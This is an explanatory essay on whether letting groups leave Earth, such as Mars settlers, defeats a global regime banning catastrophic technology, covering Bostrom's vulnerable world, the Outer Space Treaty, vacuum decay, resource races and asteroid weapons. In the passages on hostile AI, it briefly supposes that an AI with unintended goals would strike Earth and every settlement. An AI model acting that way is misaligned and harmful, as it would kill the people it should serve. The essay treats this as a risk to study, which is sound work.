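# Whether letting groups leave defeats a global safety regime

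## What a global safety regime is and what leaving it means

A global safety regime is a worldwide authority or agreement that bans activities which could cause a catastrophe, and polices the ban. No regime that strong exists today, but philosophers have discussed what one would have to look like if a future weapon or engineered disease made it necessary. Companies are planning settlements beyond Earth, meaning self-sustaining communities of people or machines. Such settlements conflict with a global safety regime, because a worldwide ban works only if nobody can escape it.

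Suppose biologists discover a cheap way to make a pathogen that could kill billions of people after a single release. All the world's governments ban the technique, license every machine that synthesises DNA and inspect every laboratory. Then ten thousand people ask to leave for Mars because they dislike the surveillance and want to govern themselves. They want to take DNA synthesisers with them, since they won't be able to import medicine or seed and will have to make their own, but the same machines can make the pathogen. Refusing would confine ten thousand people who have done nothing wrong, while agreeing would mean that the ban applied only on Earth.

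### Why anyone proposes such a regime

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has never drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

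Humanity was lucky that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and a battery had been enough, and that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to contain the discovery. Secrecy fails because Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. A ban on nuclear physics in the United States fails because scientists elsewhere make the same discovery. Confiscating glass and batteries misses shards in the ground and stocks in cellars. In the optimistic version, many cities burn, and the survivors live with informants, police raids and summary execution for owning the wrong materials.

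Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis generalises this story. It holds that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing grave crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its worst coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely enough that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

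If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, partial measures look weak. Bostrom finds it plausible that no punishment would deter more than one person in a million. That would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, each able to destroy a city. Stopping them all would take policing that no state has yet achieved. Bostrom sketches one version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers send a drone or a patrol when something looks wrong. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Watching individuals would not stop governments that gain by striking first, so the world would also need an authority able to bind states.

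Bostrom argues that, faced with a pathogen like the one above, the world could not accept even a single state that declined to monitor its citizens, however well governed it was otherwise and however sincerely it valued privacy. He compares such a state to a failed one that shelters pirates. An inspector would see a self-governing town on Mars with its own synthesisers in much the same way, but the town would threaten Earth less. An accident there would kill Martians, and the pathogen would reach Earth only if something carried it back.

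At its most extreme, a global safety regime would be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. A global safety regime can be much more modest. The argument from black balls supports only the power to suppress acts that almost everybody condemns and to settle disputes that could end in devastation; it doesn't justify harmonising taxes or schools. But even a modest regime must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy within its remit, so nobody can be in a position to defy it there.

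Bostrom notes that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach of the planet. One successful departure could therefore end a singleton without anyone on Earth losing a war or an election.

Three terms describe what people on either side of the argument fear. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of what the future could hold. A suffering risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any so far. Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions become practically impossible to change. These outcomes can overlap, but one can also occur without another. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be lock-in and, by this definition, also an existential catastrophe, even if all its subjects lived to old age. A settlement that tormented an enormous population of its own would cause suffering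 on the scale described above while Earth remained safe.

Bostrom takes lock-in seriously. He writes that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control "might be perpetually stable", and that if it went bad, all of civilisation would go bad with it. In his 2019 paper, he repeats the worry about a single point of failure but explicitly leaves it to others to weigh. He says almost nothing there about the downsides of strong global governance, and warns readers not to infer from this that they are small.

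### Four things called exit

"Exit" here means a group leaving the regime's effective authority. Leaving Earth is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, and using "exit" for four different acts causes a lot of confusion.

Emigration is the familiar way of leaving, in which a person moves to another country and comes under its rules. Bostrom lists it among the processes that limit the damage when one state among many turns bad. Under a worldwide regime, emigrating does not free anyone from the ban, because the same ban applies in both countries.

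A group may also settle somewhere new but remain under its home country's law, as a ship remains under the law of its flag state. If the ten thousand went to Mars on these terms, they would legally still be inside the regime. Whether they were inside it in practice would depend on whether anyone could inspect the laboratories.

With independence, by contrast, the settlers stay where they are and the authority over them ends. Thomas Knapp, a libertarian commentator, thinks this is inevitable. In *Space independence just common sense*, published in The Royal Gazette, he points out that Britain lost the United States in 1783 and India in 1947, both less than 5,000 miles from London, and that Mars is about 36 million miles away at its closest.

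Finally, a state may withdraw from a treaty. Its laboratories, citizens and missiles stay where they are, but its legal obligation ends. Whether the regime's effective authority also ends depends on what the other states are able and willing to do in response.

A safety regime is in danger when a group has the means to do what the regime bans and nobody is in a position to stop it. This could happen if a Mars settlement became independent, if a strong state on Earth withdrew from the regime, or if a home country stopped monitoring a settlement still under its law.

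The security argument against allowing exit is that if one group could use something to kill billions, a ban on it protects people only while the ban binds everyone able to use it that way. If a group leaves with that ability, inspectors can no longer see what it is doing, and it may one day endanger the people who stayed.

The liberty claim is that people who have harmed nobody are entitled to leave an order they reject, and that an authority which lets no one leave makes the whole planet a prison. If that authority turns bad, a society outside its control may be the only refuge and the only working example of something better.

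### What distance does to authority

No signal travels faster than light, so distance sets a minimum time for a regime to learn of a breach. Its response then takes at least that long to arrive. The table gives this signal delay for several destinations.

| Destination | One-way signal delay | Shortest wait for a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | about 1.3 seconds | about 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | about 3 to 22 minutes, depending on the planets' positions | about 6 to 44 minutes |
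| Pluto | about 5 hours | about 10 hours |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Andromeda galaxy | about 2.5 million years | about 5 million years |

These are minimums for radio. Ships carrying inspectors, or police, take far longer.

How much a delay matters depends on the offence. Bostrom lists how long the banned technology takes to deploy and how visible the preparations are among the factors that decide whether surveillance can work. If building a weapon takes months of conspicuous work, an inspector on Earth loses little by watching Mars 22 minutes late. But if the crime takes ten minutes at a bench, an officer on Earth sees it only after it is over, and the system of tags and drones fails unless somebody on Mars is there to act. At the nearest star, the regime would wait more than eight years for the answer to a question. A government could send its rules to Andromeda with the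 settlers, but it could never amend them in time to matter, and it would learn of a violation only after several times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

A regime could go on governing within the solar system if it kept ships and staff in place, but between stars it could govern only through whatever it had sent along at the start.

### What present law allows

The Outer Space Treaty already governs people who leave Earth, though nobody designed it as a safety regime. It came into force in October 1967 and has 118 parties, according to *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026). Its text (United Nations, 2002) restricts private groups leaving Earth more than many enthusiasts assume.

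Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including private ones, which require the state's "authorization and continuing supervision." Our ten thousand settlers would need a government's permission to go, and that government would have to keep supervising them after they arrived. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its personnel, in space and on any celestial body. Article II rules out national claims to territory. Article XII opens every station on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties to the treaty, given reciprocity and reasonable notice, which is at least a starting point for an inspection system.

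The treaty does little to restrict dangerous technology as such. Article IV forbids states to install nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on celestial bodies, or to test weapons of any kind there. Keeping a stockpile of the pathogen there as a weapon would plainly break that rule, but keeping a synthesiser that could make the pathogen would not. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* explains that an amendment binds only the countries that approve it, so a majority of parties could not impose a new ban on the rest by amending the treaty.

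Article VIII also fits a first expedition better than a lasting society, because it attaches jurisdiction to a launched object and its personnel. It is unclear whether that covers a woman born on Mars in a house made of Martian brick. Her parents' government might still be responsible for her actions under Article VI, but only if they count as its "national activities".

A state can withdraw under Article XVI by giving written notice, and its withdrawal takes effect one year after the depositary governments receive the notice. It doesn't have to give reasons or meet any other conditions, a weakness that the drafters of other treaties have tried to avoid.

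Against all this stands a clause in a customer contract. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the rocket company SpaceX, applies ordinary national law to services on Earth, on the Moon and in orbit around either. For services on Mars, or on the way there, its terms have the customer "recognize Mars as a free planet" and agree that no government on Earth has authority over what happens there. Disputes are to go to "self-governing principles" that the settlers will establish in good faith when they arrive. (The next section of the same contract sends all disputes to the American Arbitration Association.)

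Lawyers have criticized the clause. Antonino Salmeri (2020), in *No, Mars is not a free planet, no matter what SpaceX says*, argues that it is void because the United States owes other countries supervision under Article VI and keeps jurisdiction under Article VIII, and a company cannot release its government from either by contract. Jeffrey Phaup also concludes that the clause is void, and identifies the United States as the only state with jurisdiction over SpaceX's craft. Salmeri also objects on political grounds that early settlers would depend on the company for their survival and any chance of returning to Earth, so principles agreed "in good faith" between the two would be whatever the company wanted.

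Salmeri and Phaup seem plainly right about the text of the treaty, but it is less clear how much that text matters in practice. Barentine and Venkatesan, who are astronomers, write that the treaty has no real means of enforcement and no mechanism that could definitively settle a dispute. They also see the United States compromising on its Article VI duties in favor of the private companies that launch from its soil. They still consider the treaty the best instrument available.

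An early Martian town's need for supplies from Earth would hold it to the rules. Salmeri uses this dependence to argue that control from Earth would be legitimate in the early stages, but accepts that a mature community, with a working structure and a proper division of powers, would be entitled to independence. Knapp's colonial examples overlook this dependence, since the American colonists of 1783 didn't rely on Britain for air. Earth's leverage would shrink as the town learned to make its own air, food and spare parts, and a settlement is supposed to become self-sufficient. The regime would therefore lose its hold on the settlers as they became more capable of building what it forbids.

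Some people want to leave for this reason. In a 2009 essay for Cato Unbound, the investor Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal, wrote that no truly free places remained in the world and named cyberspace, settlements at sea and outer space as possible ways out. He wrote that outer space offered "a limitless possibility for escape from world politics", but he did not expect the libertarian future of science fiction before the second half of the century. In the essay, Thiel complains about taxes, bailouts and the welfare state. A regime confined to preventing mass death would leave nearly all of that alone, so a person could share all of Thiel's politics and still accept laboratory inspections.

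By 2025 Thiel sounded less sure that distance would put settlers out of a government's reach. UnHerd (2025) quotes Thiel as telling the *New York Times* that Mars "was supposed to be a political project", but in 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, came to believe that the American government and its AI would follow the settlers there. Musk had reportedly gone quiet when Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company Google DeepMind, remarked that his AI would be able to follow Musk to Mars. The physics supports Hassabis's remark. Once Mars has computers to run it, software can be sent there by radio, without the ship that inspectors would need, and the first part arrives within 22 minutes.

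## Which bans a departing group could defeat

The ten thousand people leaving for Mars would endanger some of a global safety regime's bans more than others, depending on where the harm would fall if they broke them. A pathogen that leaked from their laboratory would kill settlers and perhaps nobody else. A missile launched from Mars could reach Earth. A few speculative dangers would kill everyone in the galaxy, no matter who set them off.

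The philosopher Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, calls two communities "catastrophe independent" if a catastrophe in one does not necessarily cause a catastrophe in the other. Gottlieb uses the idea to argue that settlements could save humanity from extinction, but grants that hardly any two communities are independent for every kind of catastrophe. The same test can show which bans a departing group could defeat. If Earth and Mars are independent with respect to some harm, Earth can let the Martians run the risk and stay safe itself, but otherwise Earth's safety depends on how careful the Martians are.

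Which bans a departing group could defeat also depends on the regime's purpose. Its founders might want to protect the people of Earth, or every being that can suffer, wherever it lives.

| Where the harm falls | Example | If the regime protects Earth | If the regime protects every mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance contains it | A leaked pathogen | Departure leaves the ban intact and may help it | The settlers lose the ban's protection |
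| Settlers can send it back | Weapons, a hostile AI | Departure defeats the ban, and Earth must rely on its defences | The same, and other settlements need defences too |
| It spreads without limit | Vacuum decay, self-replicating probes | Departure defeats the ban | Departure defeats the ban |
| It stays inside the settlement | Digital minds that suffer | Departure leaves the ban intact | Departure defeats the ban |
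| It wastes what nobody yet owns | A race to seize stars | Departure matters only if Earth wants those stars | Departure weakens the ban |

### Harm that distance contains

Some advocates of space settlement think that dangerous research belongs off Earth. In *Not so dark skies*, a reply in The Space Review to a book against settlement by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, Al Globus argues that thousands of kilometres of vacuum could separate a laboratory from all other life, and that people could destroy the facility if an experiment went badly wrong. *Facing Arguments Against Space Settlement* (2021), an article in *Ad Astra*, proposes special-purpose settlements for such work and adds that vacuum and radiation kill most dangerous pathogens. Gottlieb agrees that distance would insulate the research.

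Distance does seem to protect Earth from accidents on Mars. A pathogen can escape from a laboratory on Earth when one infected technician goes home, but to get here from Mars it would need a spacecraft, and the voyage would serve as a quarantine. The probe Mariner 7 took 128 days to reach Mars in 1969. On a crewed trip of that length, a disease that kills within weeks would be noticed long before landing, though a disease that caused no symptoms for a year would get through, as would a frozen sample.

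Space agencies already address a version of this problem through planetary protection rules, which cover both carrying Earth's microbes to other worlds and bringing harmful material back. The University of Edinburgh's Centre for Engineering Biology observes that these rules, like those for genetic engineering on Earth, began strict and loosened as scientists learned more about what containment required. Loosening them is sensible when the new knowledge is reassuring, but it wouldn't be with a pathogen designed to kill billions. Earth would therefore have to keep its quarantine strict for as long as anyone on Mars had the synthesisers.

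If Earth did that, the settlers' departure would leave its ban intact, and might strengthen it. Some biologists will want to study the forbidden pathogen for good reasons, such as making a vaccine. If they have a lawful place to do it, fewer will be tempted to do it secretly on Earth.

Globus's argument supports moving dangerous research to an isolated habitat off Earth, but it gives little support for letting the researchers leave the regime. If someone can destroy a laboratory when an experiment goes wrong, the laboratory is still under someone's authority, with inspectors close enough to notice the problem and weapons close enough to end it. An independent town would not tolerate either. Globus also concedes to Deudney that more settlements would mean more teams inventing things, and so more unforeseen threats. He answers that one such threat could wipe out Earth, but it would take a much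 bigger one to wipe out every settlement as well.

Vacuum also stops organisms but not instructions. A settler could radio the pathogen's genetic sequence to a sympathiser on Earth within minutes. The regime's licences for DNA synthesisers would then be the only protection, because the sequence is harmless to someone who has no machine to build it. If the regime had relied on keeping the sequence secret instead, the first transmission would defeat its ban. Unlike a ban on knowledge, a ban on equipment can survive the departure of people who know how to use it.

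### Harm that settlers can send back

Distance gives much less protection against things that people build to send somewhere. Gottlieb repeats the philosopher Toby Ord's point that an AI with goals its makers did not intend would probably strike every settlement if it struck Earth. Likewise, an AI that struck a settlement would probably strike Earth too. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, Deudney worries that Earth could not stop its colonies from building an unfriendly AI.

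Globus suggests that even a superintelligence might find it hard to cross the vacuum between settlements. This is more plausible for robots than for software, which can travel by radio to any unsecured computer.

Gottlieb gives a better reason not to worry. A superintelligence would threaten its makers wherever they lived, so people on Mars would be no safer and should want legal limits on it as much as anyone. This danger should deter settlers who judge it to be as great as people on Earth do. It will not deter settlers who are sure their own system is safe, and they may have left because the regime would not let them build it.

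Once a group has left, a ban can no longer stop it from building weapons or hostile AI, so the regime has to stop whatever arrives at Earth. How bad that is depends on whether attack or defence takes fewer resources across such distances, and on what defences Earth has kept.

### Harm that spreads without limit

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) sorts catastrophes by their reach. Humanity could survive volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and nuclear war by living on several planets, and supernovae by living around many stars. Stone then lists dangers that might destroy a civilisation of any size, and guesses two probabilities for each.

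| Danger | Chance that it is real | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 100% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| War with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
| Contact with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
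| Collapse of society, or loss of what makes it valuable | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

A self-replicating probe would land, build copies of itself from local material and send them onward. Somebody could program it to destroy any civilisation it found. Strange matter is a hypothetical form of matter, more stable than ordinary matter, that might convert whatever it touched into more strange matter.

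These are personal estimates, and Stone calls them guesses. Some are barely guesses, because Stone gave all speculative physics a default of 10 per cent, including particle decay, time travel, changed constants and other universes. If the four were independent, those defaults alone would imply a 31 per cent chance that at least one could end a galactic civilisation, and nobody has evidence for a number like that. Stone also suspects that the list contains fewer than half of the real dangers, which may be true but doesn't help decide what to ban.

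Vacuum decay deserves the most attention, because physicists have a theory of it. The vacuum is the state in which the fields that fill space have their lowest energy. If that energy is lowest only compared with nearby states, like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill, physicists call the state a false vacuum. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), measurements of two particles, the Higgs boson and the top quark, suggest that the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, has a state of lower energy at a much higher value. If the field reached that state in one place, the change would spread as a bubble at about the speed of light. Inside the bubble, particles would become much heavier and atoms would collapse. Other disasters leave rocks, gas and dust that might one day form new stars, as Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* points out, but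 vacuum decay would not.

*Destroying the universe* (Damon Binder, 2026) compares the decay of a false vacuum to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. Forming a bubble releases energy ε per unit of volume but takes energy σ per unit of surface area, so a bubble of radius *r* requires a net energy of 4π*r*²σ − (4/3)π*r*³ε. This energy peaks at *r* = 2σ/ε. Bubbles smaller than that shrink away, and larger ones keep growing. Chance almost never produces a large enough bubble, so even a false vacuum should last vastly longer than the current age of the universe. The concern for a safety regime would be somebody making such a bubble on purpose.

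For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues identified 105 qualified researchers and got answers from 20. On average, the respondents put the chance that our vacuum is false at 45.6 per cent, though six answered 50, often to mean that nobody can know. They were then asked how likely it was that, if the vacuum is false, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Eleven answered zero, some arguing that the early universe was hotter than any experiment could be and would already have triggered it. Five answered 90 per cent or more, arguing that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do anything the laws of physics permit. The paper gives the average as 18.8 per cent, which cannot be quite right, since five answers of at least 90 among twenty already bring the average to 22.5. With either figure, multiplying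 the two averages gives roughly one chance in ten that such technology could reliably trigger decay.

Binder puts the figure at about 25 per cent, also as a personal estimate, with roughly 10 points from the Higgs field and 16 from less understood instabilities in quantum gravity. The Higgs route needs less than a kilojoule, under a quarter of a food calorie, but a great many Higgs bosons would have to converge as a single coordinated shell, and debris from ordinary collisions would ruin it. Tiny black holes might also work, but with existing methods an accelerator able to make them would be nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Existing colliders are no danger, because cosmic rays with about fifty times the energy of the largest one have struck Earth throughout its history.

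Lukas Finnveden replied to each item on Stone's list. On vacuum decay, Finnveden objected that the survey's figure of about 50 per cent was the probability that the vacuum is false, and that the physicists thought a deliberate trigger much less likely. Stone replied that 50 per cent was a personal estimate, influenced by a respondent who was certain that technology can eventually do whatever physics allows. Finnveden's counterexample to that claim was a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms. Physicists can calculate how one would behave, but nobody could build it, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. Binder's account of the Higgs shell supports Finnveden, since the shell breaks no physical law but there is no known way to make one.

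Finnveden also doubts that self-replicating probes would end an advanced civilisation, which could watch for them and destroy them before they became dangerous. In Stone's scenario, which comes from the novelist Charlie Stross, the probes kill less advanced civilisations. The entries for superintelligence and aliens depend on attack beating defence, but Finnveden's best guess is that defence has the advantage. Those entries may also count vacuum decay twice, as a danger in itself and as a weapon. Another critic, in the discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, thinks that a galaxy-wide catastrophe would be possible only if present physics were deeply wrong, and would rather speak of unacknowledged "tail risks" than of probable doom. Stone replies that any single entry may be wrong, but that they are probably not all wrong.

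The critics have the stronger argument about the list as a whole. People could shoot at replicating probes, but vacuum decay would give them nothing to shoot at and no time to act. The bubble wall would arrive almost together with the first light from it. If settlers at the nearest star triggered vacuum decay, people on Earth would have 4.2 years to live and would not know it. Binder calculates that settlers expanding at nearly the speed of light could stay ahead of bubbles that started behind them, but this would not help people who stayed home.

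Departure would therefore completely defeat a ban on triggering vacuum decay, though not soon, if decay can be triggered at all. Binder thinks it very unlikely that anyone, including the ten thousand on Mars, could trigger it with the resources of the solar system. Their distant descendants might, with the resources of a galaxy and no authority near enough to stop them. Binder concludes that *if* the vacuum is false and somebody could trigger its decay, letting everyone settle space without rules would be unwise. Binder's estimates imply a 75 per cent chance that the rule would be unnecessary, but a 25 per cent chance that it would be needed is high when everything is at stake.

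In a follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), Stone adopts another blogger's name for the idea. The name echoes Bostrom's vulnerable world, but in Bostrom's version a distant settlement might survive.

### Harm that stays inside the settlement

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and may be able to suffer or flourish. Suppose the regime forbids anyone to create such minds and torment them, and a settlement on Mars does so anyway, for entertainment or because frightened workers work faster. This endangers nobody on Earth, so if the regime exists to protect Earth, its ban works as well as before and its officials have no reason to intervene.

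A regime that exists to protect every mind has a legitimate interest in what settlers do after they leave. Gottlieb holds that a being has a welfare if and only if it is capable of conscious experience. On this view, some beings may matter more than others, but where they live makes no difference, and a conscious program would count. A departing group defeats a ban based on this view as soon as it leaves, even if it never sends anything back.

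Distance helps contain a pathogen, but it makes it harder to stop a departing group from creating minds that suffer. Forethought, a research organisation, notes that from space a computer full of blissful minds would plausibly look the same as one running copies of some particular person. Presumably a computer full of miserable minds would look no different. Outsiders who did find out might be unable to intervene if star systems are easy to defend. In the very long run, the expansion of the universe will carry distant galaxies so far apart that nothing can pass between them, and outsiders could then never reach the victims. Forethought observes that this separation would stop vacuum decay in one galaxy from reaching the others, but would not prevent suffering.

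A ban on suffering catastrophes would need careful drafting, because any large new population will contain some suffering. Gottlieb calls an outcome a suffering catastrophe only if lives on the whole are vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. People also disagree about how much suffering should weigh against happiness. Gottlieb borrows a thought experiment in which David Althaus asks how many happy inhabitants a utopia would need before you would create it, if it also contained 100 people in extreme agony. Someone who answers "a thousand" can treat cruelty in a settlement as one drawback among several, while someone who answers "no number is enough" may consider it a sufficient reason to forbid departure.

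Gottlieb gives some grounds for optimism. Much suffering is a by-product of getting something cheaply, as with factory farming, and people would stop causing it if they could have the product without it. Settlers would find it impractical to keep cows and pigs in space, so they would have a strong reason to improve lab-grown meat. This argument is convincing for cows but less convincing for digital minds, which are easy to copy and whose owners may not know whether the minds feel anything.

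Even a regime concerned only with Earth might have a selfish reason to care about cruelty within a settlement, because that cruelty could eventually lead to deaths on Earth. Stone thinks the most likely motive for deliberately destroying a galactic civilisation would be a wish to end suffering on an enormous scale. This is highly speculative, since it requires both suffering on that scale and a weapon that may not be possible.

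### Races for unclaimed resources

The remaining harm is waste. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asks what happens if settlers spread from star to star and nobody can enforce a claim to a star before reaching it. He assumes that whoever arrives first keeps the star, that settlers' values vary, and that the expansion lasts long enough for the fastest settlers to dominate its edge.

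Each settlement grows for a while, builds launching equipment, and then uses its remaining resources *R* to build probes, each of which takes *C*. Only one probe in *A* survives the journey, so each settlement founds, on average, *G* = *R*/(*C* × *A*) new ones. If *G* is greater than one at the frontier, some settlers can launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, found fewer settlements, and still not die out. They become the new frontier, and others then overtake them in the same way. This stops only when *G* has fallen to one. By then each settlement uses everything it has to launch probes, and on average only one of them survives to found another settlement. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy fuel and moves on.

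Forethought thinks it unclear how much of a star's energy anyone could use up this way. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that, in any case, those who care only about expanding need not win the race. He imagines one civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and another that only wants to expand. The first can expand just as hard and create happy lives afterwards. The extra instructions its probes carry might slow them by one part in a trillion, which would leave them a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. In an endless universe even that delay would eventually lose them the race, but cosmic expansion limits how many galaxies anyone can reach, so the race has an end. The plan also need not change on the way, because computers can check copies of it against each other. Hanson replied that this could work for settlers who controlled a large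 share of the early frontier, but that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

*Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives another reason to doubt Hanson's wildfire scenario. His settlers make short hops over many generations, so selection has plenty of time to favour the fastest. Long-range probes would cross the same space in a few generations, leaving selection less time, although competition among the settlers might still change their strategy.

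Shulman shows in the reply that patient settlers could keep up, but expects them to burn resources too while speed still matters. So if a departed group raced while the regime held its own probes back under a ban on racing, the group would take most of the stars, and the regime would have a strong reason to drop the ban and race as well. One departure could therefore undo the ban without harming anyone. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, which suggests that any agreement against racing should exist before the first fast probes leave.

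A regime meant only to prevent mass death could ignore all this, but one that also guards against existential risk could not if racers might take nearly everything and make nothing worthwhile of it. Shulman thinks an even split is more likely, and if that split involved no waste, half of the future's potential value could still remain.

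## Whether a settlement could return as a threat

A group that left with the means to build weapons or hostile AI would endanger Earth only if it had a motive to attack and a weapon that could reach Earth. The danger would also depend heavily on how much warning people on Earth had. Daniel Deudney is so pessimistic about this that in *Dark Skies* (2020) he urges humanity not to settle space for at least several centuries.

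### Deudney's case against settlement

Deudney wants more space science and more satellites to monitor arms control treaties. He also accepts that humanity must leave Earth in the very long run, as Crawford (2022) points out in a review titled *Dark Skies*. But he objects to people settling elsewhere before they learn to govern themselves safely at home. His book lists six dangers, which Al Globus summarises in his reply for The Space Review.

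| Deudney's name for it | What he fears | How grave he thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Malefic geopolitics | Wars between worlds and between species | Catastrophic |
| Natural threat amplification | People steering asteroids at Earth | Catastrophic |
| Restraint reversal | States on Earth abandoning treaties on weapons and other dangerous technology | Serious |
| Hierarchy enablement | Outside threats pushing Earth towards totalitarian government | Serious |
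| Alien generation | Settlers becoming new species with no feeling for humans | Existential |
| Monster multiplication | Disasters that nobody has thought of yet | Existential |

Restraint reversal gets one of the lower grades, but a safety regime might face it first because it doesn't require anyone to attack. Governments find it easier to give up a weapon when their rivals give it up too. If the ten thousand settlers on Mars built a military AI that the regime forbids, generals on Earth would want one as well, and the regime would have to refuse them while knowing almost nothing about the settlers' intentions. The ban could collapse on Earth even if the settlers never threatened anybody.

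Globus replies that nobody can know centuries in advance how treaties will work out. Tension with settlements may matter little, and a treaty can do harm if one side cheats. He thinks it unwise to give up the safety of living on many worlds for such an uncertain gain. That is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to stop all settlement, but it is less helpful to an official deciding whether to let one group leave with forbidden equipment, because the tension in that case is easy to foresee.

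Deudney's worry that settlements would build AI that Earth had banned applies to other technology too. The engineer Kenneth Roy, who thinks many of Deudney's arguments are flawed, makes a similar point about redesigning human beings. Roy (2020) writes in *Dark Skies*, another review named after the book, that even if Earth and most settlements gave it up, a single isolated settlement could carry on and produce something "quite alien and perhaps anti-human". Globus finds some comfort in distance, because a hostile group on Earth could strike suddenly, whereas one approaching from the Kuiper Belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, might take years, and Earth would see it coming.

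In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) also describes a future solar system as an archipelago in which "Island Earth" would be at a disadvantage in a war. One reason is gravity. A craft needs a speed of 11.2 kilometres per second to escape from Earth but only about 5 from Mars, so lifting a kilogram off Earth takes nearly five times as much energy. Lifting one off a small asteroid takes almost none. Gravity would also add energy to weapons aimed at Earth. Anything that falls to Earth from far away gains at least 11.2 kilometres per second on the way down, which gives each tonne of it the energy of about 15 tonnes of TNT.

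### Asteroids as weapons

The weapon that worries Deudney most is an asteroid. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. They estimated that a system able to change an asteroid's speed by about a metre per second would have roughly 100 opportunities for misuse for every opportunity to save the planet. According to *why making asteroid deflection tech might be bad*, a blog post on their argument, bodies at least 5 kilometres across hit Earth about once in 20 million years, or a one in 200,000 chance per century. If the chance of someone misusing the system were higher than that, it would do more harm than good against asteroids of this size.

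Crawford wants humanity to settle space but agrees with Deudney here. If nobody governs the space between worlds, Crawford thinks a malign actor is almost certainly more likely than nature to hit Earth with a civilisation-destroying asteroid in the next few centuries. This is a limited concession, because natural impacts of that size are so rare that an attack could be more likely and still be very improbable. An attack also wouldn't require a malign ruler. Roy worries about a single deranged pilot with control of an asteroid or a starship, and the space-warfare scholar Bowen notes that someone could also deflect an asteroid towards Earth by accident.

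A regime could hardly give up asteroid deflection altogether. In December 2024 astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 and at first gave it a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. They have since ruled that out, but Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026), in *Enabling planetary defense*, take the episode as a sign that the world needs international agreements ready for immediate use. Deudney would leave deflection to an international consortium, which makes sense as long as everyone who can move an asteroid belongs to it, but a group that had left the regime would not belong.

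Globus gives many reasons why asteroids make bad weapons. Earth travels its own diameter along its orbit in about seven minutes, so a defender can make an asteroid miss by delaying it slightly, while the attacker has to get the timing and the path exactly right. A large asteroid may not pass near enough to a particular target for hundreds of years. Any sensible planetary defence programme would already be tracking the asteroid and would notice if somebody moved it. A spy inside the tracking agency might hide the change, so Globus wants several independent agencies to track asteroids.

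Ruhl (2024) makes a similar case in *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, written for the charity Founders Pledge (SSSB stands for "small solar system body"). An attacker has to make the asteroid hit Earth, while a defender can send it anywhere else, so better deflection helps the defender more. RAND Corporation analysts quoted by Ruhl found that an attacker willing to wait a month or two could routinely find small asteroids with the force of nuclear weapons, but that the attack itself would still take months at best. The quarrel might be over by then, so the threat would not be much use in a negotiation. A terrorist could also make a biological weapon for far less money.

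Some of these reasons weaken once people live elsewhere. A state on Earth that dropped a large asteroid on its enemy would suffer from the darkened sky too, but settlers on Mars would not. Ruhl accepts that settlements may make an attack on all of Earth more tempting, though he doubts that Martians would see everyone on Earth as one enemy. They might have friends in some countries, or want the planet intact.

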